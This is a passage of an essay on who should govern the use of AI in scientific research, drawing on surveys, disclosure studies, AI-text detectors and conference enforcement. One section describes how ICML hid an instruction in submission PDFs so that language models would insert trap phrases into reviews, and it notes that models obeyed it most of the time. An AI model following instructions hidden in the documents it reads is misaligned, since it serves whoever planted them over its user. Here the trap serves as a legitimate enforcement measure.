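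Individual supervisors can't do much about this. In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), an academic refuses to serve when students use generative AI for their writing, partly because reading and editing AI text for them is a poor use of time. That is reasonable for one academic, but a student can usually find another examiner, so the department has to set the rule for the whole cohort. Gross and colleagues, however, found few university policies that explicitly address dissertation research.

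Even a departmental rule that students do some work without AI puts them at a disadvantage if employers elsewhere count papers. Hiring committees could reduce this disadvantage by reading fewer papers per candidate and questioning candidates about them, since unaided practice builds the skills needed to answer. Funders could pay for the extra months the work takes. Without changes like these, the rule puts the burden of preserving a whole field's skills on the people with the least secure jobs.

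### Entry-level research jobs

Many people learn research in a paid job before or instead of a doctorate. Research assistants in economics clean data, write code and run the first estimates, all tasks AI does well. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, examined the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share that thanked a research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it.

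The decline is small, and economists may have changed whom they thank as well as whom they hire. Papers that disclosed AI use were generally not concentrated in the series where thanks had declined. The exception was a series on statistical methods, where only two of 28 papers in 2026 thanked a research assistant and eight disclosed AI use. Wallsten noticed this only after looking through every series. Papers appear long after the work is done, so the effect of the newest AI may not be visible yet. Wallsten's own study hints at what may be coming, because Claude carried it out under his direction and ChatGPT replicated it.

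Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had fewer junior scientists. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* quotes a researcher who worries about "proxy graduate students", AI systems that do a student's routine tasks for less money. A laboratory that replaces an assistant with AI saves a salary, but the whole field bears the loss of a future scientist. A rule about how students practise can't help people nobody hires, so a funder that wants to protect training may have to pay for some junior posts even when AI could do the work more cheaply.

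### What a field has to keep

A field needs enough people who can explain its methods, notice when AI gets something wrong, and keep working if a particular AI system disappears, but not every member has to keep every skill. The field can lose a skill that none of these tasks requires. It should keep the skill of working out protein structures by experiment, because experiments provide an independent check on the structures that AI predicts.

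The number of trainees a field needs depends on how long people stay active. A field that wants 60 people who can determine structures by experiment, each active for 30 years, has to add two a year. If only one trainee in three stays in research, it has to train six a year. If the field stops training people, the loss will hardly be noticeable at first. If the specialists' ages are evenly spread, 30 will still be active after 15 years, but the youngest will be halfway through their careers and nobody will have taught a beginner in that time.

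The 60 shouldn't all work in one laboratory, because it might close, and they have to keep practising. If the drop in the colonoscopists' detection rate was even partly due to a loss of skill, a specialist who always works with AI may soon lose their expertise. To see which skills are at risk, a learned society could ask its members which methods they have carried out without AI in the past two years, and which of those they have taught to someone else.

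## Who should decide, and what researchers say

If a task is to be reserved for people, whether to keep them trained in a skill that AI has taken over or for another reason, somebody must have the authority to require it. Researchers know the work best, so this section begins with the tasks they would hand over to AI. Several surveys since 2024 have asked them about individual tasks, but the results depend heavily on how the questions were worded and who chose to answer.

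### What researchers would hand over

Doctoral students have given some of the most detailed answers. In May and June 2025 the publisher Springer Nature asked 3,785 of them, in science and medicine and from 107 countries, how comfortable they were with using AI tools such as ChatGPT for five research activities. Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, give the counts, which work out as follows:

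| Task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Neither, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the literature | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| Tracking the literature | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Writing an article | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% | 24% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% | 21% |

Angelini and Lyrvall also grouped the students by their pattern of answers. The largest group, at 44%, was fairly comfortable with using AI to deal with the literature and less comfortable with other uses. They call this pattern a "division of labour", though the group's answers were less clear-cut than the name implies. On designing experiments, 36% of its members were comfortable and 33% were uncomfortable. Another 34% of the students disliked nearly every use, 16% were happy with nearly every use, and 7% mostly answered that they didn't know.

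The question was about "using" AI, which covers both getting help with a task and delegating all of it. A student who is comfortable with AI for data analysis may want it to fix a line of code or to run the whole analysis, and the answers don't distinguish the two.

*Nature* came closer to asking about approval in another 2025 survey, of about 5,000 researchers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?*, 65% thought it acceptable to use AI to write all or part of a paper, and 90% had no problem with using it to edit or translate. People can think a practice is permissible and still dislike doing it themselves, so these results don't necessarily contradict the students' discomfort about writing. The 65% figure also doesn't distinguish between using AI to write a single paragraph and using it to write a whole paper.

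The publisher Wiley instead asked whether AI or people do a task better. In its 2024 survey of nearly 5,000 researchers, a majority believed that AI already outperformed people in more than half of 43 possible uses, Business Wire reported. When Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers a year later, they thought AI was ahead in less than a third of uses, according to Research Information's *Researchers’ AI expectations undergo “significant reality check”*. Over the same year, the share of researchers who used AI at all rose from 57% to 84%. Researchers seem to have become less impressed with AI as they used it more.

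The education-technology writer Stephen Downes notes that Wiley's report labels some uses of AI "humans preferred", and he thinks AI has advanced significantly since the survey. If researchers prefer humans for a task only because AI did it badly in 2025, their preference is a temporary reason for keeping the task from AI and doesn't justify a lasting rule.

Some scientists would give AI much of the work but keep people responsible for the judgments. *有了AI，人的科研能力是否会退化* (陈 and 崔, October 2026) collects statements from researchers in China for the newspaper Guangming Daily. Ye Tao, an engineering professor in Beijing, would let AI screen papers, tidy data and even propose whole research plans, but would leave people to decide why a question is worth studying, what an experiment can prove, and what to believe in the end. Chen Xiaole, who studies peptides (short chains of amino acids) in Fujian,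 uses AI to predict at an early stage which components deserve more work, provided that people can trace how it reached each prediction. Chen also wants people to keep the judgment, but in practice AI already influences which components get any attention.

Ai2, an institute that builds open AI models, interviewed 17 American scientists and found no single boundary for what AI agents should do, as EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, many welcomed help with code, large datasets and repetitive paperwork. One early-career biologist was deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills to teach future students. A main finding was that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on.

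### What researchers do

Fewer researchers use AI to write papers than approve of doing so. Only 8% of the researchers in *Nature*'s survey said they had done it, although some may not have wanted to admit it.

Peer reviewers have adopted AI faster than publishers have set rules for it. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). In a smaller survey by IOP Publishing, a physics publisher that doesn't permit AI-written reports, about a third of 348 researchers said they used AI when reviewing. Most of the same researchers said they would feel uncomfortable if someone used AI to assess their own papers (Feetham-Walker, *How is AI used in peer review?*, 2025).

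Usage records don't depend on what scientists are willing to admit. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who had joined OpenAI's free plan for academic researchers. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading or writing. The Chinese technology site 智东西 reports that 68% of the scientists sent at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. Scientists supplied a specific question in about 35% of those messages, asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea in 36%, and asked it to propose the question in 23%.

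More than a quarter of the scientists had also used AI to assess manuscripts, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). Software categorized the messages. To protect privacy, nobody read them, so the researchers couldn't check the categories by hand. The scientists had signed up for a free AI subscription, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

Researchers' use of AI for peer review differs a great deal between countries and fields. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that in the Frontiers survey, 77% of researchers in China used AI for peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. The rate among early-career researchers was 61%. If a journal's own referees use AI at these rates, a ban on AI in peer review would require most of those in China to change how they work, but fewer than a third of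 those in North America.

Among the doctoral students, those in science and engineering had about 36% higher odds than medical students of being in the group that disliked nearly every use of AI rather than the division-of-labour group. Their stage in the doctorate made no clear difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more*, economists had the highest adoption of coding agents in Anthropic's survey of social scientists, at 39%. Researchers in the survey with typically male names used them more than twice as often as those with typically female names. A rule that lets people delegate analysis would therefore help some groups more than others, at least at first.

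### What a majority can settle

In the OpenAI study, 98% of the scientists who answered a questionnaire expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* reports that in a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists the same year, 63% thought the risks of using AI to help analyse data and literature outweighed any benefits. The two surveys had very different samples and questions. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), OpenAI's respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all of them thought AI would bring it sooner. Somebody could believe that and still think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

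Whether a survey finds a majority can depend on how the pollster treats people without a view. In the doctoral survey, 1,892 of 3,785 students were uncomfortable with using AI to write an article, one short of a majority. Leaving out those who answered "neither" or "don't know" raises the figure to 62%, and a learned society could truthfully report either number.

The IOP result is a bigger problem for settling the matter by vote, because the same researchers might support AI in peer review as overworked referees and oppose it as authors. A journal that polled only its referees would leave out the people whose papers they judge.

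Scientists may use AI without endorsing it. Almost 60% of the scientists in the 2026 *Nature* poll believed they would fall behind if they didn't use AI. A scientist who believes this can use it every day and still want a rule that limits everyone's use, including their own.

Surveys help predict whether people will follow a rule. A ban on AI summaries of the literature would be unpopular with doctoral students, and a department that imposed one would have to work hard to enforce it. Surveys can also show that people want guidance. eWeek's *AI Usage By Researchers Varies Depending on Their Career Phase* reports that 63% of researchers in Wiley's first study named the lack of clear guidance and training as a barrier to using AI. But if most referees think AI can judge a paper's importance, that doesn't show whether researchers will still understand the findings in their field, or whether authors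 are entitled to a human decision.

A debate at a workshop in Lucca in April 2026 shows why the question of who should govern AI in research should be asked separately from whether AI is good for research. Researchers voted on a motion that the benefits of generative AI in research outweigh its risks and that academia's existing self-regulation is sufficient to manage them. The motion passed by 10 votes to 6 before the debate and 9 to 8 afterwards. Castellacci and colleagues report that the people who changed their position still accepted the benefits but no longer thought self-regulation was enough. The group was tiny and consisted mostly of economists, so the numbers mean little. But because the motion combined two claims, someone who likes AI and wants outside rules had to vote against it, just like someone who thinks AI does more harm than good.

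### Polanyi and the self-governing republic

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case for letting scientists govern themselves in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagines a group of people assembling a large jigsaw puzzle. A leader who assigned the pieces would slow the group down, because nobody knows in advance how the pieces fit. The group does better if everyone works in sight of the others, so that whenever one person fits a piece, the rest can see what next steps are possible. Scientists coordinate in much the same way when they read each other's results and use them to choose their next problems.

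Polanyi thought that scientific opinion should maintain standards. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and their neighbours can judge work a little further away. These overlapping areas connect the whole of science, so a chemist has indirect grounds for trusting an astronomer. Polanyi thought that outsiders who tried to steer research towards useful ends would only damage it, because its uses are unpredictable. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme where neither could think of a practical use for the theory of relativity.

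On this view, the people who do the work should set the rules about AI. That is sensible for methods, because a central committee of physicists and lawyers would have little idea what an ethnographer loses by letting AI conduct the interviews.

But Polanyi's puzzle works only if people can see each other's moves and make their own. Much use of AI is invisible. 许 quotes the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who sees a huge gap between how widely scientists use AI in writing and how often they acknowledge it. And if half the people working on the puzzle privately ask the same AI where to put the next piece, they are no longer acting independently. Mutual adjustment can also produce a result nobody wants, as when each laboratory delegates more to AI because its neighbours have.

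### Kitcher and public deliberation

Polanyi's republic gives no vote to people outside science, although they pay for much of it and live with the results. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher proposes an alternative he calls well-ordered science. Representatives of different groups start with their own preferences about research. They revise these as experts explain what each line of work might achieve and as they learn what the other representatives need and why. They then agree on priorities and on moral limits to how researchers may pursue them. Kitcher contrasts this with "vulgar democracy", which adds up the public's existing preferences.

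Suppose growers at first want research on bigger tomatoes. They might give priority to drought research instead after they hear that two of the next five summers may be too dry for a normal harvest, and listen to neighbours who have already lost a crop. An opinion poll taken at the start would have missed this change.

Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher when they argue that AI should not choose research priorities, because deliberation among the people affected settles what matters. I think his 2001 book supports them less than they suggest. Kitcher requires the research agenda to match what ideal deliberators would choose, but he doesn't require anyone to hold the discussions. An AI system that reliably predicted their outcome would seem to meet that standard. To rule it out, Heidari and Mohseni need their separate argument that people are entitled to take part, which they support by comparison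 with elections. That argument seems sound for national priorities, but it doesn't come from Kitcher's ideal.

Deciding who would speak for the public is also difficult in practice. A nationally representative survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that American adults see both risks and benefits in AI. Opinion on AI isn't polarised, but Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A rule made by scientists alone would probably have more legitimacy with some voters than with others.

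### Aims for stakeholders, methods for researchers

Under Heidari and Mohseni's direction test, which combines the two views, stakeholders decide the aims of research and researchers decide its methods. In the tomato project, growers and the funder would decide that surviving drought matters more than flavour. The researchers would decide to compare trays of seedlings instead of single plants, even if the growers disagreed.

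This is a good starting point because it gives each group the decisions it knows most about. It fails when a technical choice creates a risk for someone else. For example, if the researchers recommend the bacterium too readily, growers will spend money on a useless treatment, and if the researchers are too cautious, growers will lose plants they could have saved. Heidari and Mohseni accept that the two groups must sometimes make such choices together.

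They don't say clearly whether researchers or the public should make rules about delegation. Such rules seem to concern methods, which are for researchers to decide, but they also affect the public. The individual researcher saves time by delegating, while the public may later find that nobody can check the systems it depends on. So I would let researchers decide how to use AI in a given study, and let the public decide how much independent skill a country should keep. A health ministry could reasonably require that some people remain able to analyse a drug trial without AI, and leave statisticians to say what those people need to know.

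Heidari and Mohseni include human institutions among the "stakeholders" who would share authority over the goals of science. Taken literally, that would include an AI company that pays for research. They clearly don't intend this, since they treat companies as outside actors whose conduct the community should judge. A funder that adopts their division should say which institutions it means.

### How far each claimant's authority goes

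Researchers know their own work best, so a rule that ignores their judgment will fit that work badly. But they can't see the combined effect of their individual choices. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, which found that AI saved respondents nearly seven hours a week on average. The scientists also reported a backlog of untested hypotheses and a tilt towards safer questions. Each researcher benefits from the time saved, but if nobody asks the risky questions, everyone is worse off.

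The head of a laboratory can see more, including which student has stopped writing code, and so is well placed to set rules about who does what from day to day. Rules that would reduce the number of papers the laboratory publishes are better set elsewhere, because its head competes with others who may not have such rules.

A discipline can set a rule for all its members, who know which steps produce understanding in their field. The mathematicians who issued the 2026 declarations on AI exercised this kind of authority. But they could not force anyone to comply, and a discipline's senior members may speak for it without asking the junior ones.

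Journals and funders have the power that disciplines lack, because researchers need publications and money, but they should not regulate everything they can. A journal is entitled to set rules about what its readers must be able to rely on, including disclosure and who is responsible for a claim. It has less right to dictate how a laboratory trains its students. A public funder can require more because it acts for taxpayers, but only for the projects it supports. Heidari and Mohseni would have funders ask each applicant for an AI-use plan, similar to the data management plans that many already require. Applicants would explain where they intend to use AI and how they will continue to understand and direct the work.

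Governments can bind everyone, including companies and privately funded laboratories. This makes law suitable for dangers to third parties, such as patients. But it is a blunt way to decide whether graduate students should write their own literature reviews, because legislators can't know the needs of every field and laws are hard to change when new AI models arrive.

The people affected by research have the strongest claim to decide its aims, but hardly any way to do so. A funder can put growers or patients on the panel that sets its priorities, just as ethics committees already include an outsider. The funder should ask them which questions matter and what risks they would accept, but doesn't need their views on which statistical package AI may run.

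### Companies already make rules

AI companies aren't usually listed among those who govern science, but their decisions about what their products will do affect thousands of laboratories at once. This is clearest when they block tasks. When Anthropic published *Claude accelerates protein design*, it was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model and planning an access programme for scientists. This in effect barred biologists from delegating those tasks to the company's best system, though no biological society had asked for it. Under an access programme, the company would also decide who counts as a scientist.

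A company has good reason to restrict a model that might help someone make a weapon, and it may know the model's risks better than outsiders do. But its restrictions are meant to prevent misuse, so they won't match the tasks that a field wants to keep for people for the sake of understanding. A biologist shouldn't assume that a task is suitable for AI just because the software allows it.

Default settings are less visible than refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) introduced Claude Science, a workbench that combines the tools researchers commonly use and, by default, produces records that others can audit. Another company's workbench might display an AI interpretation as soon as the analysis finishes, so researchers would see it before forming their own. Most would probably never change the setting.

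Free access to AI can also change how researchers work. 智东西 reports that OpenAI's plan for academics had 20,000 members in 33 countries by mid-November 2026, and that the company intended to open a new round for up to 150,000 more. Few learned societies could change the habits of so many researchers in half a year.

Universities and funders have some influence as customers. A university that buys 5,000 licences can ask the company to provide logs, turn the interpretation feature off by default, and give notice before withdrawing a model. Heidari and Mohseni also favour open or publicly governed models, so that the scientific community can hold the designers to account. Ai2, which builds research agents itself, proposes that scientists help write the tests these agents have to pass, including whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence or opens files without permission. This would give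 researchers a say before a product reaches them.

### Interests on each side

Researchers who want to reserve tasks for humans are often defending their own jobs. Castellacci and colleagues warn with unusual frankness that governments may cut research budgets if academics show that AI can do a large share of the work. They conclude that researchers have a shared interest in telling the public that AI redistributes their labour without reducing it. That claim may well be true, but researchers would have the same interest in making it if it were false.

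Researchers also have reasons to want more delegation. A professor with a tight budget gains from replacing an assistant with AI, and a referee with overdue reviews gains from having AI write them. So we can't assume that researchers as a group will be too strict. Established researchers also lose little from rules that are hard on beginners, since they already have the skills and the jobs.

The companies' interest is simpler, because they sell the tools. They also produce much of the evidence about how scientists use those tools. All three people who wrote the OpenAI study work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor, and most of those who wrote the Google study work for Google. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with the company's own product. Outsiders don't have these records, so they couldn't easily do this work. The studies also report some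 unwelcome results, such as Google's finding about safer questions.

Marketing deserves more suspicion. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* states, citing the company's own interviews, that 91% of scientists want more AI in their research, then presents the product as the answer to their worries about trust. Publishers also have a stake. Frontiers runs its peer review on a platform that uses AI, and it published its survey with recommendations that would help reviewers use AI more.

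AI products have contributed to the arguments for restricting them. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that a review by ChatGPT led Mohseni to suggest basing the direction test partly on a society's right to govern itself. This doesn't make the argument worse, and an AI company would be unlikely to want its product to recommend it. But ChatGPT's involvement shows how hard it would be to find advice on this subject that AI companies and their products haven't influenced.

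If the people making a claim stand to gain from it, others should check the claim rather than dismiss it. Suppose a society of statisticians proposes that a qualified statistician must approve every AI analysis, which would create work for its members. A journal could have statisticians approve a random half of its accepted analyses, then have outsiders count the serious errors in both halves. If approval made no difference, the statisticians would need to show that their members' understanding was worth paying for in itself. A company that claims its agent needs no supervision should face the same test, and should not choose the papers used in it.

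### One project, three answers

Suppose a public funder pays for a study of how tomato-growing families cope with repeated droughts. Two researchers will interview 80 growers and analyse the interviews reflexively, treating their own reactions as part of the interpretation. The funder, the researchers' learned society and the journal they plan to submit to each have a rule on AI. The rules below are invented, though the society's resembles the 2025 statement by qualitative researchers.

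| Body | Its rule | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | AI may analyse the transcripts, and the agreed AI-use plan pays for one week of checking | Withhold or reclaim the money |
| Journal | AI may help with analysis if the authors disclose it and answer for the conclusions | Reject the paper |
| Learned society | Members should not use generative AI for reflexive analysis | Criticise the study |

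The journal and the society have different rules, but the researchers can obey both by not using AI. Many conflicts between rules are like this, because one body permits what another forbids. The strictest rule that the researchers can't avoid then prevails, whether or not it is the best one. If the field's leading journal banned AI analysis, researchers who hoped to publish there would have to follow its rule from the start of their studies. The journal would then be setting the method even for studies it later rejected.

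The funder's rule conflicts with its budget, which makes AI practically necessary. Reading each transcript three times, at 90 minutes per reading, would take 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work, but the grant pays for only one week.

In practice the funder's rule will prevail, because the funder acts first, has a contract, and can ask for its money back. The journal sees the study only when it is finished, and then accepts what the funder allowed. The society can do little unless its members happen to referee the paper.

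Heidari and Mohseni's division leads to a different result. The funder is entitled to decide what it wants the study for. It may want a quick account of growers' complaints in time for next summer's drought plan, or it may want to understand why some families give up farming after one bad year and others don't. The society is better placed to say what a reflexive analysis requires. So the funder should decide whether to do a reflexive analysis, and the society's rule should apply if it does.

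If the funder chooses the quick account, the researchers can have AI sort the transcripts, spend a week checking its work, and publish the result as a summary of themes. If the funder wants the reflexive analysis, it should pay for the other eight weeks.

The society's claim would be weaker if its members disagreed about the rule, as qualitative researchers do about the 2025 statement, because a rule that half a field rejects doesn't have the discipline's authority. The journal's approach would then be a better fallback, since disclosure lets readers on either side judge the study for themselves.

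The growers also have a say. If the consent form promised that only the two researchers would read the interviews, none of the three bodies can release the researchers from that promise, and the researchers would have to ask the growers again before giving the transcripts to an AI system. The researchers should also check the software before uploading anything. If the university's AI tool lists the main themes of every document on upload, they will have read the tool's interpretation before starting their own, even if all three bodies had forbidden it.

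## How reservations are checked and how they fail

Rules that reserve a task for people are usually about how someone worked, but editors, funders and departments mostly see the finished product. Whichever rule applied to the growers' interviews, nobody outside the project could see whether the two researchers followed it. The paper could look the same whether they read all 80 transcripts or had AI find the themes and then rewrote them in their own words. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a hypothesis who thought of it, and even a colleague in the next office can't tell whether someone with a paper open on the screen is reading it.

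Enforcers have tried asking people what they did, looking for traces of AI in the text, setting traps, and questioning people about their work. The results have varied widely.

### Asking authors to disclose

The largest study of disclosure is *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which PNAS published in 2026. About 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu then searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a statement that AI had helped with the writing, and found one in 76 papers, or about 0.1%.

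The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. By then, roughly 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it. The ratio is approximate because the method estimates AI text across large groups of papers and can't distinguish text that AI polished from text that it wrote. Many authors may not have been required to declare anything. But even if only one in ten of the papers without a declaration needed one, authors left out about four required declarations for each one they made.

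AI use also grew at much the same rate in journals with and without policies. About two-thirds of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in those journals, so the policies may have prompted few of the disclosures. He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may be too recent to have had an effect.

Other counts are higher but still far below actual use. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that 3.3% to 5.7% of authors declared AI use in manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) cites a study that found declarations of AI use in two of 200 randomly chosen articles, although 62% of researchers say they have used AI at some point in their work.

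Authors have good reasons not to disclose their use of AI. He and Bu suggest that many don't know how much use requires a statement, or fear that referees will think less of them. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects the problem to get worse once departments use disclosures to judge people, because people will then word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. The *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026) comes from CoNRS Section 2, a committee that evaluates researchers for France's national research centre. It advises job candidates on how to declare AI use and also discusses how AI affects the criteria for assessing them, so a candidate who reads both parts has a reason to understate that use.

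Conferences have had the same problems. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a top algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. The rule was vague, the organisers rarely disciplined anyone who broke it, and few of the honest authors gave enough detail to be useful. Kretschmer still wants conferences to require disclosure, but in much more detail.

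ICLR said it would reject 2026 papers that made extensive use of AI without disclosing it. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has dropped its ban on AI-generated text and will require disclosure in 2027, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). A disclosure rule may suit authors better than a ban, but it is no easier to enforce, because to catch someone breaking either rule, organisers have to find out for themselves that AI wrote the text.

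### Do better forms help?

A better disclosure form can help authors who don't know what to write. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) argues that publishers treat disclosure as simple reporting, although the task is demanding and authors worry about how their AI use will look. It concludes that a tick-box is not enough.

Under GAIDeT, the delegation taxonomy, authors name who delegated each task, so an editor knows whom to question. The CRediT-AI approach instead keeps CRediT's roles and records AI's part under each. That is less work for a journal that already collects CRediT statements, but CRediT has no role for interpretation, so authors would have no obvious place to declare that AI had decided what their results meant.

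An author can leave either form blank or fill it in falsely, so an editor also needs something to compare it with. Assadi's *AI Policy* (2026) requires a research group at the University of Waterloo to keep every prompt and response from each project, and any data given to the AI. Assadi wants these records to be far more extensive than the paragraph that conferences ask for. A supervisor could check that paragraph against the records, although a student who wanted to hide something could use a private account.

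An easier improvement is to require a statement about AI use from everybody. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* suggests that every paper contain an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if it only says that the authors used no AI. An author who wants to hide AI use then has to lie instead of saying nothing, and a lie is easier to punish if evidence turns up later.

### Detectors and false accusations

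Early software for detecting AI text performed poorly. OpenAI's detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. The company withdrew it within six months. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for a test of English as a foreign language (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written.

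The best detectors have since improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial product, Pangram, could keep false alarms on human text to 0.5% or less and still detect AI text well. Whether that is good enough depends on how many people break the rule. If m is the share of reviews that break it, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of honest reviews that it flags, then:

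share of accusations that are false = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + sm)

The table applies this to 10,000 reviews. It compares OpenAI's 2023 detector with a modern one that flags 0.5% of honest reviews and is assumed to catch 95% of dishonest ones.

| Reviews that broke the rule | 2023 detector: correct and false accusations | Modern detector: correct and false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 correct, 891 false (97% false) | 95 correct, 50 false (34% false) |
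| 5% | 130 correct, 855 false (87% false) | 475 correct, 48 false (9% false) |
| 20% | 520 correct, 720 false (58% false) | 1,900 correct, 40 false (2% false) |

When fewer people break a rule, an editor can rely less on a detector to enforce it, because a larger share of the people it flags are innocent. At 1% misuse, even the modern detector is wrong about one in three of the people it flags. A flag is therefore enough reason to question a reviewer, but not to punish one. If false alarms are still more common among people writing in a second language, their risk is higher than the average rate suggests.

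Even when a detector correctly identifies AI use, the referee may not have broken any rule. If a journal lets referees polish their wording with AI, the detector may flag a referee who assessed the paper themselves and had AI fix the English, but miss one who retyped AI's opinion.

### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used a trap instead. For 2026 it had two policies for reviewers. One forbade AI, and the other let reviewers use it to help them understand a paper and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, say that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. ICML warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that breaking their assigned policy could get their own papers rejected.

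The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, where a language model would find it but a human reader wouldn't. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would probably submit both phrases. A person then checked every review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the trap.

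This caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted the reviews and dismissed the 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person who had to review in return for submitting the paper was among those caught. The rejections affected 398 of the reviewers; the other 108 had no current paper tied to their reviewing. Any innocent co-authors of the rejected papers lost their chance of publication too.

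Penalties this severe need strong evidence, and ICML had it. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even one review. By contrast, the modern detector in the table would flag about 50 honest reviews in every 10,000.

The trap missed a lot, though. Reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the output, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The rate among people under the strict policy must therefore have been higher, though nobody knows by how much. The method also can't catch a reviewer who asks AI what is wrong with a paper and then writes the review themselves, the use that matters most if the aim is to keep the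 judgment human.

### Testing what people understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has mostly stopped trying to control how authors work. Its organisers complain that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them, and then can't answer questions at the meeting. The 99 members of the 2027 programme committee voted for several experiments. Authors and reviewers may use AI and should disclose how. Submissions carry their authors' names and are public, so that people have to take responsibility for them. Reviewers can also put a public paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality.

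STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. AI may help with the slides but may not present. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

A video is a better test than a written statement, but an author can still rehearse a script that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording. If one of five authors understands the paper, the video doesn't show whether the other four do. STOC also listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, so watching every 25-minute video once would take 694 hours, or about seven for each committee member. If three people watched each video, each member would need about 21 hours. STOC's call for papers gives 1 February 2027 as the deadline for decisions, so it is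 too early to say whether the videos will expose anyone.

STOC also limits each author to five submissions. This is its easiest rule to check, since it only requires counting names, but it hasn't kept the numbers down. The two previous conferences received about 800 papers each, and the organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. A limit per person does little when many new authors submit. ICLR tries to address this in 2027 by allowing most authors 20 papers but limiting people who have never published at a major AI conference to one each.

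Hiring committees can question candidates live. After a working group at the Simons Institute reported on AI in theoretical computer science, a group of theory faculty proposed that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to examine more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at the board. Fortnow thinks departments could reasonably follow this proposal.

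The first half of the proposal is already common in Europe. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch funders also judge a track record on a few publications. Asking for fewer papers doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. Fortnow, as a department chair, asked candidates for a single paper and isn't sure it was always read.

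The two halves of the proposal depend on each other. If a committee asks about only one of three works, chosen at random, a candidate who doesn't understand one of them has a two-in-three chance of not being asked about it. The committee therefore has to ask about all three, which it couldn't do if there were thirty.

Questioning people shows whether they understand a result but reveals little about where it came from. A candidate could have AI find a proof, spend two months studying it, and pass. That would satisfy Heidari and Mohseni, but not Branas and Levine if AI had also supplied the research question. No interview will reliably reveal whether it did.

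### Signing without judging

A rule that requires human sign-off can fail even when everyone obeys it. The person who must sign off looks at the AI's output, finds nothing obviously wrong and approves it, and the record shows a human decision.

The best-known experiment on this, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

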